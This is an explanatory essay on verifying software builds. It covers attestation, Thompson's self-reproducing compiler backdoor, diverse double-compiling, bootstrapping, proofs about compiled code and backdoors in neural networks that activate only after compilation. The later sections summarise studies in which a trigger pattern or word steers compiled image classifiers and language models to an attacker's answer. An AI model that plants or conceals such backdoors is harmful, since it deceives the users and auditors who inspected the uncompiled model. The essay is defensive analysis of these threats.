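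The same kind of hardware can show a remote user which software a server is running. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) reviews this technique for several kinds of processor. The user sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement of the software it started. The random number stops the server from replaying an old answer. If the measurement matches a public build, the user knows what the server loaded, though not whether someone has since broken into it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this to services whose owners keep their code secret. An attestable build signs the hash of the private source together with the measurement of the resulting program. A user can then link the running service to one fixed version of the source without seeing the program or the source, but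 someone the user trusts still has to read that source.

### Whether provenance can replace reproducible builds

People who would rely on provenance alone can point out that it already works for software that nobody can rebuild exactly. This includes some programs compiled with NVIDIA's nvcc and some phone software that contains signatures made during the build. Those signatures often have to include random numbers to keep the key safe. Provenance also covers closed-source software. It is available as soon as the file is, and a program can check it in moments, whereas users would have to wait for a rebuild. Providing it takes maintainers little work, while making a build reproducible may take a lot.

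The argument for rebuilding is that provenance comes from the build process itself, which an attacker may have taken over. SLSA acknowledges that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting attestation can repair the damage. An independent rebuilder does not share the project's caches, tokens or release accounts, so a clean rebuild would have exposed TanStack's malicious files, provided that rebuilding the packages normally produced identical files. Anyone can also repeat the comparison years later without needing anything from the original build service.

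Ordinary provenance therefore cannot replace rebuilding, because it fails against the attacks that rebuilding is meant to catch. It is still worth having because it stops simpler impostors and gives rebuilders a commit to start from, although this has so far raised their success rate only slightly.

Attestable builds are a much closer substitute, since the project doesn't control the hardware that monitors the build. But they would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack by themselves, because the hardware would have signed the hash of the altered release instructions, and someone would still have had to notice the change.

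Attestable builds also depend on reproducible ones. If the image that starts in the protected machine contains a hidden flaw, every file built there may inherit it. Hugenroth and colleagues want this image to be reproducible so that outsiders can check it. *Kettle* (2026), a later system of the same kind, makes both its program and its image reproducible.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the trusted hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a proof that a specific compiler produced a given program from a given source. Users could check the proof without repeating the compilation or trusting a chipmaker. Hugenroth and colleagues consider such proofs slow and computationally heavy compared with trusted hardware.

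Attestable builds would help most where outsiders cannot rebuild the software themselves. NVIDIA, for example, could build its closed CUDA libraries this way and publish the signed documents while keeping the source secret. Outsiders could then confirm that each library came from one fixed version of that source, and an auditor with access to the source could confirm which version. If independent rebuilds already reproduce a package, users would gain nothing by giving them up for attestable builds.

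## Trusting the compiler: hidden compiler backdoors and ways to rule them out

Rebuilders and attestable builds both run a compiler, which they almost always download as a finished binary. Someone could have tampered with that binary, as with any other artifact. Compiling the compiler again from its public source does not rule out tampering, because that job also needs a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used this circular dependency to hide a backdoor that appears in no source code.

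### Thompson's compiler

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles. For example, an existing copy of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, compiles GCC's source code to produce the next copy. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), begins with a harmless effect of this practice.

In C, a programmer writes "\n" for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source has a rule that amounts to "if you see \n, produce \n". The source never gives the character's number, but the existing compiler binary contains it and puts it in the next binary it compiles. Suppose a programmer wants to add "\v" for a vertical tab. The old binary rejects source that uses "\v", so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, then compiles the compiler and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v" in the source.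 From then on the number is only in the binary, and each new version gets it from the binary that compiled it.

A backdoor can be inherited in the same way. Thompson's target was login, the Unix program that checks passwords.

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognizes login. When the compiler translates login, it produces a version that also accepts a password the attacker knows.
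2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognizes the compiler's own source. When the compiler translates that source, it inserts both pieces into the new binary.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the clean source.

Anyone can now read the source of login and of the compiler and find nothing wrong. Compiling the clean compiler source still gives a corrupted compiler, which then gives a corrupted login. The second piece of code has to insert a copy of itself, which is a standard exercise. Thompson shows a short program that prints its own source, and points out that such a program can carry any other text.

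Today an attacker might target the part of llama.cpp's server that checks access keys. The malicious code could also be in an assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine instructions, or in a linker.

Before his lecture, Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces it to a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, which described a backdoor that could maintain itself in a compiler for the PL/I language. Thompson also seems to have tried the attack on colleagues. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, people in another department noticed that their compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. They rebuilt it from assembly code, which unintentionally removed the backdoor.

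No self-reproducing compiler backdoor has come to light in widely used software, though attackers have infected programming tools in simpler ways. jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, points to a virus that spread through the Delphi programming system in 2009 by altering a library that Delphi put into every program it compiled. In 2015, app developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to their iPhone apps. Reinstalling clean tools and recompiling fixed both problems. LiteLLM's attackers didn't need a self-reproducing backdoor either, and someone deciding which checks to set up first should probably start with other checks. Such a backdoor still matters because it could end up in everything that people compile with the corrupted binary and its descendants, and Wheeler estimates that one knowledgeable person could write it.

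The attack can also break by accident. If developers rewrite the part of login that the backdoor looks for, the backdoor stops working, and if the part of the compiler it looks for is rewritten, it disappears at the next recompilation. Wheeler warns against relying on this, since an attacker can include several patterns and needs only one to keep matching.

### Why a rebuild still matches

Suppose Alice publishes a copy of llama.cpp compiled with a GCC that inserts a backdoor. Bob rebuilds it from the same clean source with the same GCC, as rebuilders normally do, so his copy gets the same backdoor and the hashes match.

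Bob might then check GCC itself by compiling its clean source with the corrupted binary. The binary detects GCC's source and reproduces itself byte for byte, so GCC also appears to match its source.

Bob can't rule out a backdoor in Alice's compiler by building llama.cpp with Clang and comparing the result directly with her GCC build. The two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source, so their outputs would differ even if neither compiler had a backdoor.

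### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a way around this in a short 1998 post, and Wheeler developed it in his doctoral dissertation as diverse double-compiling. It relies on a compiler's output depending on what the compiler does, not on which instructions it consists of. Two binaries of GCC without backdoors, one compiled with GCC and one with Clang, contain different bytes, but both apply GCC's rules for translating code, so they should produce identical files when they compile the same program.

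To check a compiler binary A against its source s, Bob needs a second compiler, T.

1. He compiles s with T. The result, stage 1, is a version of the compiler with different bytes from A.
2. He compiles s again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
3. He compares stage 2 with A, byte for byte.

If c(source, compiler) stands for the file that comes out of a compilation, the check is whether

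A = c(s, c(s, T)).

This version assumes that A was compiled by an earlier copy of itself. If another compiler made A, often an older release, Bob uses that parent's source in the first step. With s<sub>P</sub> for the parent's source and s<sub>A</sub> for A's, the general formula is

A = c(s<sub>A</sub>, c(s<sub>P</sub>, T)).

Suppose the source s contains a rule to compile multiplication by 8 as a shift of three binary places to the left, which gives the same answer and is faster on many processors. T has no such rule and uses an ordinary multiplication, so stage 1 contains multiplications wherever s multiplies by 8. But stage 1 also contains the shifting rule, because it was compiled from s, so it produces shifts when it compiles s. Stage 2 therefore has shifts in the same places as A, and T's way of generating code no longer affects the result.

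If A contains Thompson's backdoor, stage 1 does not, because T compiled it from clean source. Stage 1 then compiles that source without adding the backdoor, so stage 2 doesn't contain it either and differs from A.

### Why the second compiler can have flaws

T can be slow, produce slow programs or lack features that s doesn't use. It may even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor stays inactive while T compiles s.

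| What T does when it compiles s | If A is clean | If A has Thompson's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Translates it correctly | Match | Mismatch |
| Translates it correctly, but would corrupt some other program | Match | Mismatch |
| Introduces an unrelated error or backdoor that changes the next compiler | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Introduces the same backdoor | Mismatch | Match |

Bob could accept a bad compiler only in the case shown in the last row. An attacker would have to corrupt T as well and make it recreate A's corruption exactly. Bob can make that harder by choosing a T from a different company, or one that long predates the compiler he is testing. He can also repeat the test with several choices of T, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

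Using a trusted compiler for everything is often impractical, because a compiler good enough for one slow check may be far too slow or limited for daily work.

### Assumptions and results

Wheeler proved the method correct with an automated theorem prover. A match shows that A corresponds to its source under two main assumptions. T must translate the parent's source correctly, and the parent's source, when translated correctly, must produce a compiler that compiles A's source correctly. Bob must also trust the machine he works on and the program that compares the files, because a corrupted comparison program could report a match even if the files differed.

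A compiler with no hidden backdoor passes the test only if its output doesn't depend on chance, the date or which compiler built it, and if Bob has the exact source, settings and libraries that went into A. Otherwise, he gets a false alarm. Diverse double-compiling therefore works best on a compiler whose build is already reproducible. Wheeler recommends first checking whether A can reproduce itself from s. In his experience, compilers often fail this check because organizations don't record everything that went into the original build.

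He tested four compilers. The first was tcc, a small C compiler. The test exposed a defect in how tcc widened 8-bit numbers and a problem with how it handled some floating-point constants. After he dealt with these, the files matched. The next two were small compilers for the language Lisp, one clean and one that a researcher had deliberately corrupted, and the test caught the corrupted one. The fourth was GCC, for which he used Intel's compiler as T. The files matched only after many attempts that he and a colleague had expected to work. One obstacle was an outdated way of calling a small Unix tool.

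These results show that the method works on an industrial-size compiler. They cover only the versions tested, so each new release of GCC needs a new test. A match also doesn't show that the source is harmless, and the test covers only what Bob includes in it. For example, GCC writes its output as assembly text and hands it to a separate assembler, so a corrupted assembler could defeat the check unless Bob tests the assembler too.

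### Starting from a program small enough to read

Bob still needs a T he has some reason to trust. The Bootstrappable Builds project, which split off from Reproducible Builds in 2016, aims to avoid ready-made compilers altogether. Its developers begin with a seed, a binary so small that a person can check every byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. They use that tool to build the next one, and continue until they have built a modern compiler.

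Linux distributions are normally built from much more ready-made code. According to *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018), Guix, the GNU project's package manager, built everything else from about 250 megabytes of ready-made programs. This seed included GCC, a C library and a shell, and nobody could realistically have inspected it all. Guix's developers then reduced it in stages.

| When | Size of Guix's seed |
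|---|---|
| 2018 | About 250 megabytes |
| 2019 | About 120 megabytes |
| 2020 | About 60 megabytes |
| 2023 | 357 bytes |

According to Guix, the first reduction replaced GCC, the C library, and the linker and related tools with Mes, a small C compiler written in Scheme. At first, Mes was a prebuilt binary. Nieuwenhuizen (2022), in *The Full Source Bootstrap*, submitted changes that connected Mes to a 357-byte seed, and Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that they had been merged into the main version. More than 22,000 entries in Guix's package graph now trace back to that seed, which is about 700,000 times smaller than the 2018 seed.

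The seed is a program called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes the bytes the digits stand for. Its own source is a text file that lists its bytes in this notation, with comments explaining them. For example, the digits 31 DB stand for an instruction that sets one of the processor's registers to zero. A reader can check the program's 357 bytes against the processor's manual without a compiler. Because the text and the binary contain the same information, Guix counts the seed as source.

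From there the chain goes roughly as follows.

1. Hex0 builds hex1, which builds further tools of the same kind. Each adds a convenience, such as names for places in a program, so that people no longer have to count bytes.
2. These lead to a simple assembler, and then to M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of C.
3. M2-Planet builds Mes.
4. Mes builds a version of tcc, and tcc helps to build an old version of GCC.
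5. The old GCC builds newer ones, and these compile everything else.

The 357-byte seed at the start of this chain is too small to hold Thompson's attack, which needs code that recognizes a modern compiler. Every later tool is built from source that people can read. Someone still has to read it, which is much more work than reading the seed because the later steps include whole versions of GCC.

The number 357 also excludes the existing Linux kernel that runs each step and the prebuilt copy of Guile, the language Guix is written in, that manages the process. Either could in principle interfere with the build. The separate project live-bootstrap can remove much of this dependence by starting on a bare machine with a tiny loader and building its own kernel along the way. StageX, a newer distribution for servers, also builds its compilers from a small seed and requires several people to reproduce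 and sign each package.

Other languages are harder to bootstrap. Each version of the Rust compiler must be built with the previous one. Volunteers shortened this chain by writing mrustc, an independent compiler in C++ that can build an official release of Rust. Go's developers wrote early versions of its compiler in C, so people can start with one of those. Kotlin, the main language for Android apps, is even harder to bootstrap, because building its compiler requires an earlier version of Kotlin and a build tool that depends on Kotlin.

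Most distributions have not followed Guix. Debian's machines compile each new GCC with a GCC binary from Debian's own archive, and Debian's rebuilders do the same when they check it. Bootstrapping is still useful to these distributions because it can supply the compiler T that diverse double-compiling needs. Someone could build a compiler from the 357-byte seed, use it to compile Debian's GCC source, compile that source again with the resulting GCC, and compare the second result with Debian's binary. In 2019 developers ran a smaller test of this kind, building Mes on Debian, Guix and NixOS with three different versions of GCC, and got identical files. I would be surprised if all three copies of GCC had carried the same corruption, but they all came from one project's source, so the test was less diverse than one with an unrelated compiler.

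### Proving that a compiler preserves meaning

All the checks so far compare bytes. A mathematical proof can instead show that a compiled file does what its source says, even if nobody can reproduce the file exactly. For example, if the source multiplies a number by 8 and the compiled file shifts its bits three places to the left, a proof can establish that the two agree for every 32-bit number without trying all four billion. A proof could do the same for a compiler that used a multiplication instruction instead, even though the bytes would differ.

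To produce such a proof, people precisely define what the source language means and what each machine instruction does. They then prove the statement in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that checks every step. Only a small core of that program, its kernel, has to be correct for the result to hold.

One option is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it will compile. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, a C compiler begun in France in 2005, as one of the first large successes of this approach. Its central theorem is that if CompCert accepts a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the resulting assembly code behaves in a way the source allows. In 2011 researchers in Utah tested several C compilers with millions of random programs and found more than 325 bugs. They used about six years of processor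 time testing CompCert and found no wrong translations in the parts its developers had proved correct.

CompCert's theorem does not rule out Thompson's attack on CompCert itself. The theorem is about the compiler as written in Rocq. To make it runnable, its developers translate the Rocq code into OCaml and compile it with an ordinary OCaml compiler. If that compiler's binary contained a backdoor, it could put one into CompCert, and the theorem would still be true of the Rocq code even though the running program violated it. CompCert also leaves the final steps of compilation to an ordinary assembler and linker.

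CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, closes this gap. Its developers ran it on its own source inside a proof assistant, which produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that this code does what the compiler's definition says. No unproved compiler was involved. Users who run those exact bytes can rule out a backdoor of the kind Thompson described without needing a second compiler, though they still have to trust the proof assistant and its description of the processor.

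A third approach is to check the compiler's output each time instead of proving the compiler correct. The seL4 project did this for its operating system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts that effort at 20 person-years. Four years later researchers extended the proof to the kernel as compiled by GCC. Their tools translated each compiled function into logical formulas, and automated solvers proved that it matched the C version. If GCC had added a backdoor to one of these functions, the solvers could not have completed the proof. The method covered nearly all of the kernel at a modest level of optimization, but the solvers failed on some of the more aggressive optimizations.

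Neither CompCert nor CakeML can compile the main AI programs. CompCert accepts C, but llama.cpp and most of PyTorch's native code are in C++. The seL4 researchers checked GCC's output for a small kernel, but doing the same for these AI programs would mean handling far more code. Compilers that translate neural networks into GPU code raise separate problems.

Even a compiler proved correct is guaranteed to preserve only the behaviour its theorem covers. It may still remove the step that erases a password from memory, because the usual definition of C doesn't count that step as observable behaviour. More generally, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that as AI makes proofs easier to construct, choosing the right things to prove has become the harder part of the work.

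### The 2026 proofs about compiled libraries

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code, rather than the source, of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by feeding them large numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turned such tests into formal statements and proved them. The work took a few weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs, the proofs show that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

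OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, but people still have to read the statements being proved and the model of the machine. While constructing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

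A proof about the binary removes the need to trust the compiler for the property it covers. If the compiler had introduced a memory error, the proof would have failed. But "exits normally" is a narrow property. A library with a backdoor that returned a wrong answer for one chosen input could satisfy it, and so could a malicious library that matched its malicious source. The proofs therefore don't show that the binary matches its source, and they would not replace diverse double-compiling.

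They also cover files that hardly anyone runs. The test programs were single-threaded binaries for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set, and each contained its own copy of musl, a small C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors with glibc, a larger C library. A proof about one binary does not apply to another unless someone also proves that the two behave alike.

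Work on ordinary PCs is at an earlier stage. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete run of a small program on a 64-bit PC processor, including the start-up code that glibc runs before the program's main part. Much of the difficulty comes from this start-up code, which compares two pieces of text with a routine of 316 highly optimized instructions, while musl's version for RISC-V has 14. The theorem guarantees how the program ends once its main part begins, but does not rule out a crash during start-up.

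*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proves security properties of the Arm machine code of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the widely used Signal app. Among other things, it proves that the initial key exchange is secret and that old messages stay protected if someone later steals a key. These properties are much closer to what users care about than the absence of crashes. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people must trust. If a compiler backdoor had leaked the keys from the code covered by the proof, the proof would have failed.

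Someone who relies on such a proof must still check that the file on their device contains the machine code the proof covers. Comparing hashes is enough if the publisher distributes the verified file unchanged. If the publisher packages the library into a larger program or recompiles it, somebody has to extract the code and compare it, or repeat the proof.

Proofs about source code leave a wider gap, because they don't cover the release and build process. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 proofs that the C source for parts of the XZ decoder never accesses memory wrongly. As the paper notes, the XZ attacker used the release and build process, not a memory error, so these proofs would all have held while users were installing the backdoored library. A proved compiler would not have helped either, because the backdoor's machine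 code was ready-made, not compiled from the published source.

### Processors, firmware and closed drivers

Every proof about machine code assumes that the processor behaves as modeled. Leip's theorem applies only to the processor of one test machine, and it also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with the program. Thompson had already pointed out that his attack could be carried out in microcode, the built-in instructions a processor uses for its more complicated operations. He thought a well-placed bug there would be "almost impossible to detect".

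Manufacturers distribute microcode updates without source code, and the processor accepts only updates with a valid signature. In 2025 Google's security researchers found a way to forge that signature for several generations of AMD processors. To demonstrate it, they made the instruction that should return a random number always return 4. A program that used this instruction to create an encryption key would have produced a predictable key, even if its source, compiler and binary were all correct. The attacker first needed full control of the operating system, and AMD released a fix.

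Firmware, the software built into a computer's components, poses a similar problem. Some of it starts before the operating system and keeps running alongside it. Most PC makers don't publish the source code for their firmware, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Hardware is even harder to check because a chip has no hash to compare. Even someone with the complete design would have to examine the silicon to confirm that the factory followed it.

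For AI software, NVIDIA's closed compilers are the more immediate gap. Diverse double-compiling needs the compiler's source, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the full source of nvcc. Clang can do part of nvcc's job, but its output normally goes through ptxas, NVIDIA's closed assembler. Wheeler says an attacker could hide a trigger in this kind of component. Some programs also ship GPU code in an intermediate form, which a closed compiler in the graphics driver translates into machine instructions on the user's computer, after every check on the downloaded file is finished.

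Users can avoid this part by running llama.cpp, built with open compilers, on the computer's main processor. For a large model, this is usually much slower than using a graphics card, and users still have to trust the processor's microcode and firmware.

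## Whether compiling a neural network preserves its behaviour

By default, an ordinary compiler such as GCC adds floating-point numbers in the order the programmer wrote. Compilers for neural networks regroup the arithmetic to make models faster, so a compiled model can give slightly different results from the original even if nobody has tampered with the tools. The differences are usually too small to notice, but an attacker can design a model that behaves well before compilation and has a backdoor after someone compiles it with an official compiler.

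### What a deep-learning compiler does

PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, which is called eager execution. Each operation needs at least one GPU kernel, a small program that reads numbers from the graphics card's memory, does some arithmetic and writes the results back. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) counts eight kernels for one routine step that rescales a layer's values, although the step involves little more than squaring, averaging, a square root and a few multiplications.

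A deep-learning compiler examines the whole calculation first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, describe the stages of PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile:

1. It follows the model's Python code and records the operations as a graph, which shows whose results each operation needs.
2. It rewrites the graph, for example by fusing several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to go back to memory. It then writes code for the chosen hardware, in C++ for an ordinary processor or in Triton, a language for GPU programs, for a graphics card.
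3. GCC, Clang or the Triton compiler translates that code into machine instructions.

Some compilers, such as Apache TVM, can compile a neural network in advance, and the developer then distributes the finished machine code. But torch.compile works on the user's machine while the program runs. The model server vLLM integrates torch.compile, so its users may be running machine code that nobody published and for which there is no official hash to compare.

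### Equal in algebra, different after rounding

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, use a model with only two operations to show how compilation changes results. The first operation multiplies the input by 0.1 and adds 0.3. The second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1.0:

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

TVM fused the two operations and worked out the constants in advance:

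0.1 × x + 0.2

In algebra these are the same. Now suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and x is 7.54.

- The original model calculates 0.754 + 0.3 = 1.054, which rounds to 1.05. Subtracting 0.1 gives 0.950.
- The compiled model calculates 0.754 + 0.2 = 0.954.

The compiled model's result is closer to the exact answer here, 0.954, but it no longer performs the calculation that someone inspected. Real computers keep more digits, so each difference is much smaller, but a large model performs billions of such steps.

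As in quantization, fusion can remove a rounding step. In an early fused kernel from *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, removing one changed the last binary digit of 18.4% of 75,776 results.

### Three kinds of equivalence

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. Chen and colleagues define three ways a compiled classifier C can be equivalent to the original model M.

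| Definition | What must be the same | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | Every score, so M(x) = C(x) | All possible inputs |
| Decision equivalence | The label with the highest score | All possible inputs |
| Observed decision equivalence | The label with the highest score | The inputs that someone tested |

Suppose the original model gives "cat" a score of 2.31 and "dog" 1.80, and the compiled model gives 2.310001 and 1.80. The two models are not semantically equivalent, but both still output "cat". The label can change only if compilation shifts the scores relative to each other by at least the gap between the top two, which is 0.51 here.

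Chen and colleagues tested three image models with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA card, using 100 random images for each of the 18 combinations. Compiling changed the scores in every combination, by about a millionth at most, but never changed the labels. The compilers therefore achieved observed decision equivalence but not semantic equivalence. Whether they achieved decision equivalence is unknown, because nobody can test every possible image.

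Ordinary testing can only show that a compiled model rarely differs from the original on inputs like those tested. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026), for example, checks compiled PyTorch workloads by comparing their output with eager execution. If compilation changed the label of 3% of all images, a test of 100 random images would still miss this about one time in 20. Larger samples can give a tighter limit on how often the models differ, and *ProCerDCL* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a compiled model meets such a limit. Even then, an attacker can choose an input that a random sample would almost never contain.

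*Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) points out that a check requiring identical scores can raise a false alarm because of rounding, even when the compiler is correct. Testers therefore tolerate small differences, and an attack can hide among them.

Even large errors often get past the tests. Li and colleagues examined 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from April 2024 to April 2025. In 57 of them, torch.compile had produced wrong results without a crash or warning. One such bug kept a version of the OLMo language model from training properly. The researchers also tried five existing testing tools on a set of known bugs of this kind, and the tools together found only 33.8% of them.

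### When the compiler is malicious

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applies Thompson's idea of a corrupted compiler to neural networks. The researchers altered the TVM compiler to add a small detector to a model during compilation. If the input contains a secret pattern, the compiled model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise its output is unchanged. For text, the pattern can be a particular spacing between occurrences of the word "and". The researchers searched all of Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match, so a tester would be very unlikely to trigger the backdoor by accident. The attack worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

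Inspecting the training data or the weights cannot reveal this backdoor, because it is in neither. Finding it in the machine code is also hard. When Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected copy of BERT, an older language model, the detector accounted for about 600 of the 12,000 lines in one function. People can miss such additions even in a readable model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a piece inserted into a model's graph.

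Rebuilding can expose an infected compiler or a model compiled with one. But if the attacker gets malicious code accepted into the compiler's public source, for example as support for a new chip, only source review would find it. Clifford and colleagues advise people who use models in safety-critical systems to refuse precompiled models and closed compilers.

### When the model is designed to change

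Chen and colleagues left the compiler unchanged and trained image classifiers in which the rounding difference determines the answer, but only if a small patch appears in the picture. An attacker could publish such a model on Hugging Face without needing access to the victim's computer. The victim would download the model, test it and find nothing wrong, then activate the backdoor by compiling it with an official compiler.

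The researchers tried this with six models, the same three compilers and the same two kinds of hardware, which makes 36 combinations.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch added, before compilation | The model gave the attacker's label about as often as guessing would |
| Four backdoor detectors, before compilation | Scores similar to those of clean models |
| Patch added, after compilation | The model gave the attacker's label for 96.6% to 100% of images |
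| Ordinary images, before and after compilation | The same label for at least 99.9% |

The paper's summary gives the success rate as 100%, which is right for most of the combinations. The six models were small, with 0.65 million to 21 million weights.

All four detectors were tested only on the uncompiled models, so their failure doesn't show that they would have missed the backdoor after compilation. At least one, STRIP, could in principle run on a compiled model because it works by disturbing the input and measuring how the output changes. Others need gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model, and compiled models usually can't calculate them.

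The attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know which compiler the victim uses, because some of the models turned malicious under every compiler but others did so only under a few. If the attacker does know, the backdoor can be made to work only with that compiler. For one small model, Chen and colleagues restricted it to torch.compile on a graphics card, where it worked 99.8% of the time. Under the other five combinations of compiler and hardware, the patch did no better than guessing, so even an auditor who carefully tested the compiled model on an ordinary processor would have passed it.

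### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues also looked for this weakness in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft image classifier with about 230 million downloads. They adjusted a photograph until the model's top two labels were almost tied, then checked whether compilation changed the top label. If it did, they replaced the less important parts of the picture with random values as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. They called what remained a natural trigger, and found one for 31 of the 100 models.

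This disproves decision equivalence for those 31 models, because the original and compiled versions make different decisions on the pictures the search found. The search could easily have missed triggers in the other 69, so they may not be equivalent either.

But a natural trigger is much less dangerous than a planted backdoor. Nobody put it there deliberately, and the original model's answer for the picture was already borderline, so the compiled model's answer isn't clearly wrong. The triggers are also fairly large, as the researchers acknowledge, and finding one requires access to the model and a deliberate search. Someone with that access could probably fool the uncompiled model too, since altering pictures to mislead image classifiers is a well-studied attack. Natural triggers are better evidence that ordinary tests miss real disagreements between the original and compiled models than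 that users of these 31 models are in danger.

### How far this applies to language models

Chen and colleagues tested only two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which sorted computer programs and Yelp reviews into categories. The attack succeeded 99% of the time after compilation. These models choose a label, as an image classifier does, and don't write text.

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with one to eight billion weights. When the models were compiled with torch.compile, a trigger word produced the attacker's answer 85% of the time on average. Without compilation (eager execution), the same models gave the harmless answer to about 89% of inputs containing that word.

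These results are less alarming than they may look, because the models chose between only two answers, such as "Yes" and "No", so random guessing would produce the attacker's answer half the time. When Wang and colleagues prepared the attack for torch.compile and then ran the models in vLLM, the average rate of the attacker's answer fell to 55%. The trigger still disrupted the models, which were right about 98% of the time without it, but on average it gave the attacker little control over the answer. With CUDA Graphs, another method, which speeds up a model mainly by replaying a recorded sequence of kernels, the rate was 62%. But the trigger also produced the attacker's answer in about 41% of the eager runs in that test, so the backdoor was neither reliable nor well hidden. Each figure comes from a single run per model and task.

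The evidence for longer answers is even weaker. Wang and colleagues show one model that refuses a request for hacking help when run in eager execution and agrees to it after optimization. But both answers then continue with the same sentence offering a strategy, so only the opening words changed. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) has somewhat stronger evidence that rounding can affect refusals. It reports prompts that a model refuses at one numerical precision and answers at another, with the same weights and no attacker.

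Compilation can also unintentionally disrupt the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the weights according to how good the answers were. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) tested a model of 1.5 billion weights with compilation switched on or off in each program. Training was stable if both programs compiled the model or neither did. If only one did, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

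### What a matching rebuild leaves open

If a rebuilder compiles one of Chen and colleagues' models and gets the published bytes, the match correctly shows which weights and compiler produced the file. But the file still has the backdoor, and anyone who had inspected only the uncompiled model would have found that model harmless.

| Cause of the changed behaviour | Rebuild with the same compiler | Inspection of the uncompiled model | What would remove the cause |
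|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious compiler | Matches | Finds nothing | A clean compiler |
| Model designed to change when compiled | Matches | Found nothing in Chen and colleagues' tests | Different weights, or a compiler that keeps every rounding step |
| Ordinary compiler bug | Matches | Finds nothing | Fixing the bug |

Reproducible builds thus show that compiled software came from its published source, but not that the two behave the same way. This hardly matters for most software, because people review the source as text and expect the compiler to preserve its meaning. But people learn what a neural network does mostly by running it, often in a different form from the one users will run.

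Even the same file can behave differently on two graphics cards, because their results can differ slightly, as they did in Cooper and colleagues' tests. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that such differences changed the label of one chosen picture. This worked at least 94% of the time for almost every pair of cards. The attack could target a few pictures at once but became ineffective with more than four, so it is much narrower than a backdoor that a patch triggers in any image.

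### Checking the model that runs

The simplest precaution is to test the compiled model on the same kind of card and with the same compiler version, settings and batch size that users will have. This test would have been more informative than any of the four detectors in Chen and colleagues' study. It would still show only observed decision equivalence, and the tester doesn't know which trigger to try. Holding everything constant is also difficult. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that scheduling, precision settings and the version of the inference program can change the calculation even if the batch stays the same.

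Users can instead switch compilation off and run the model in the form that people inspected. This removes the cause of Chen and colleagues' attack but makes the model run more slowly. Results can still differ between graphics cards.

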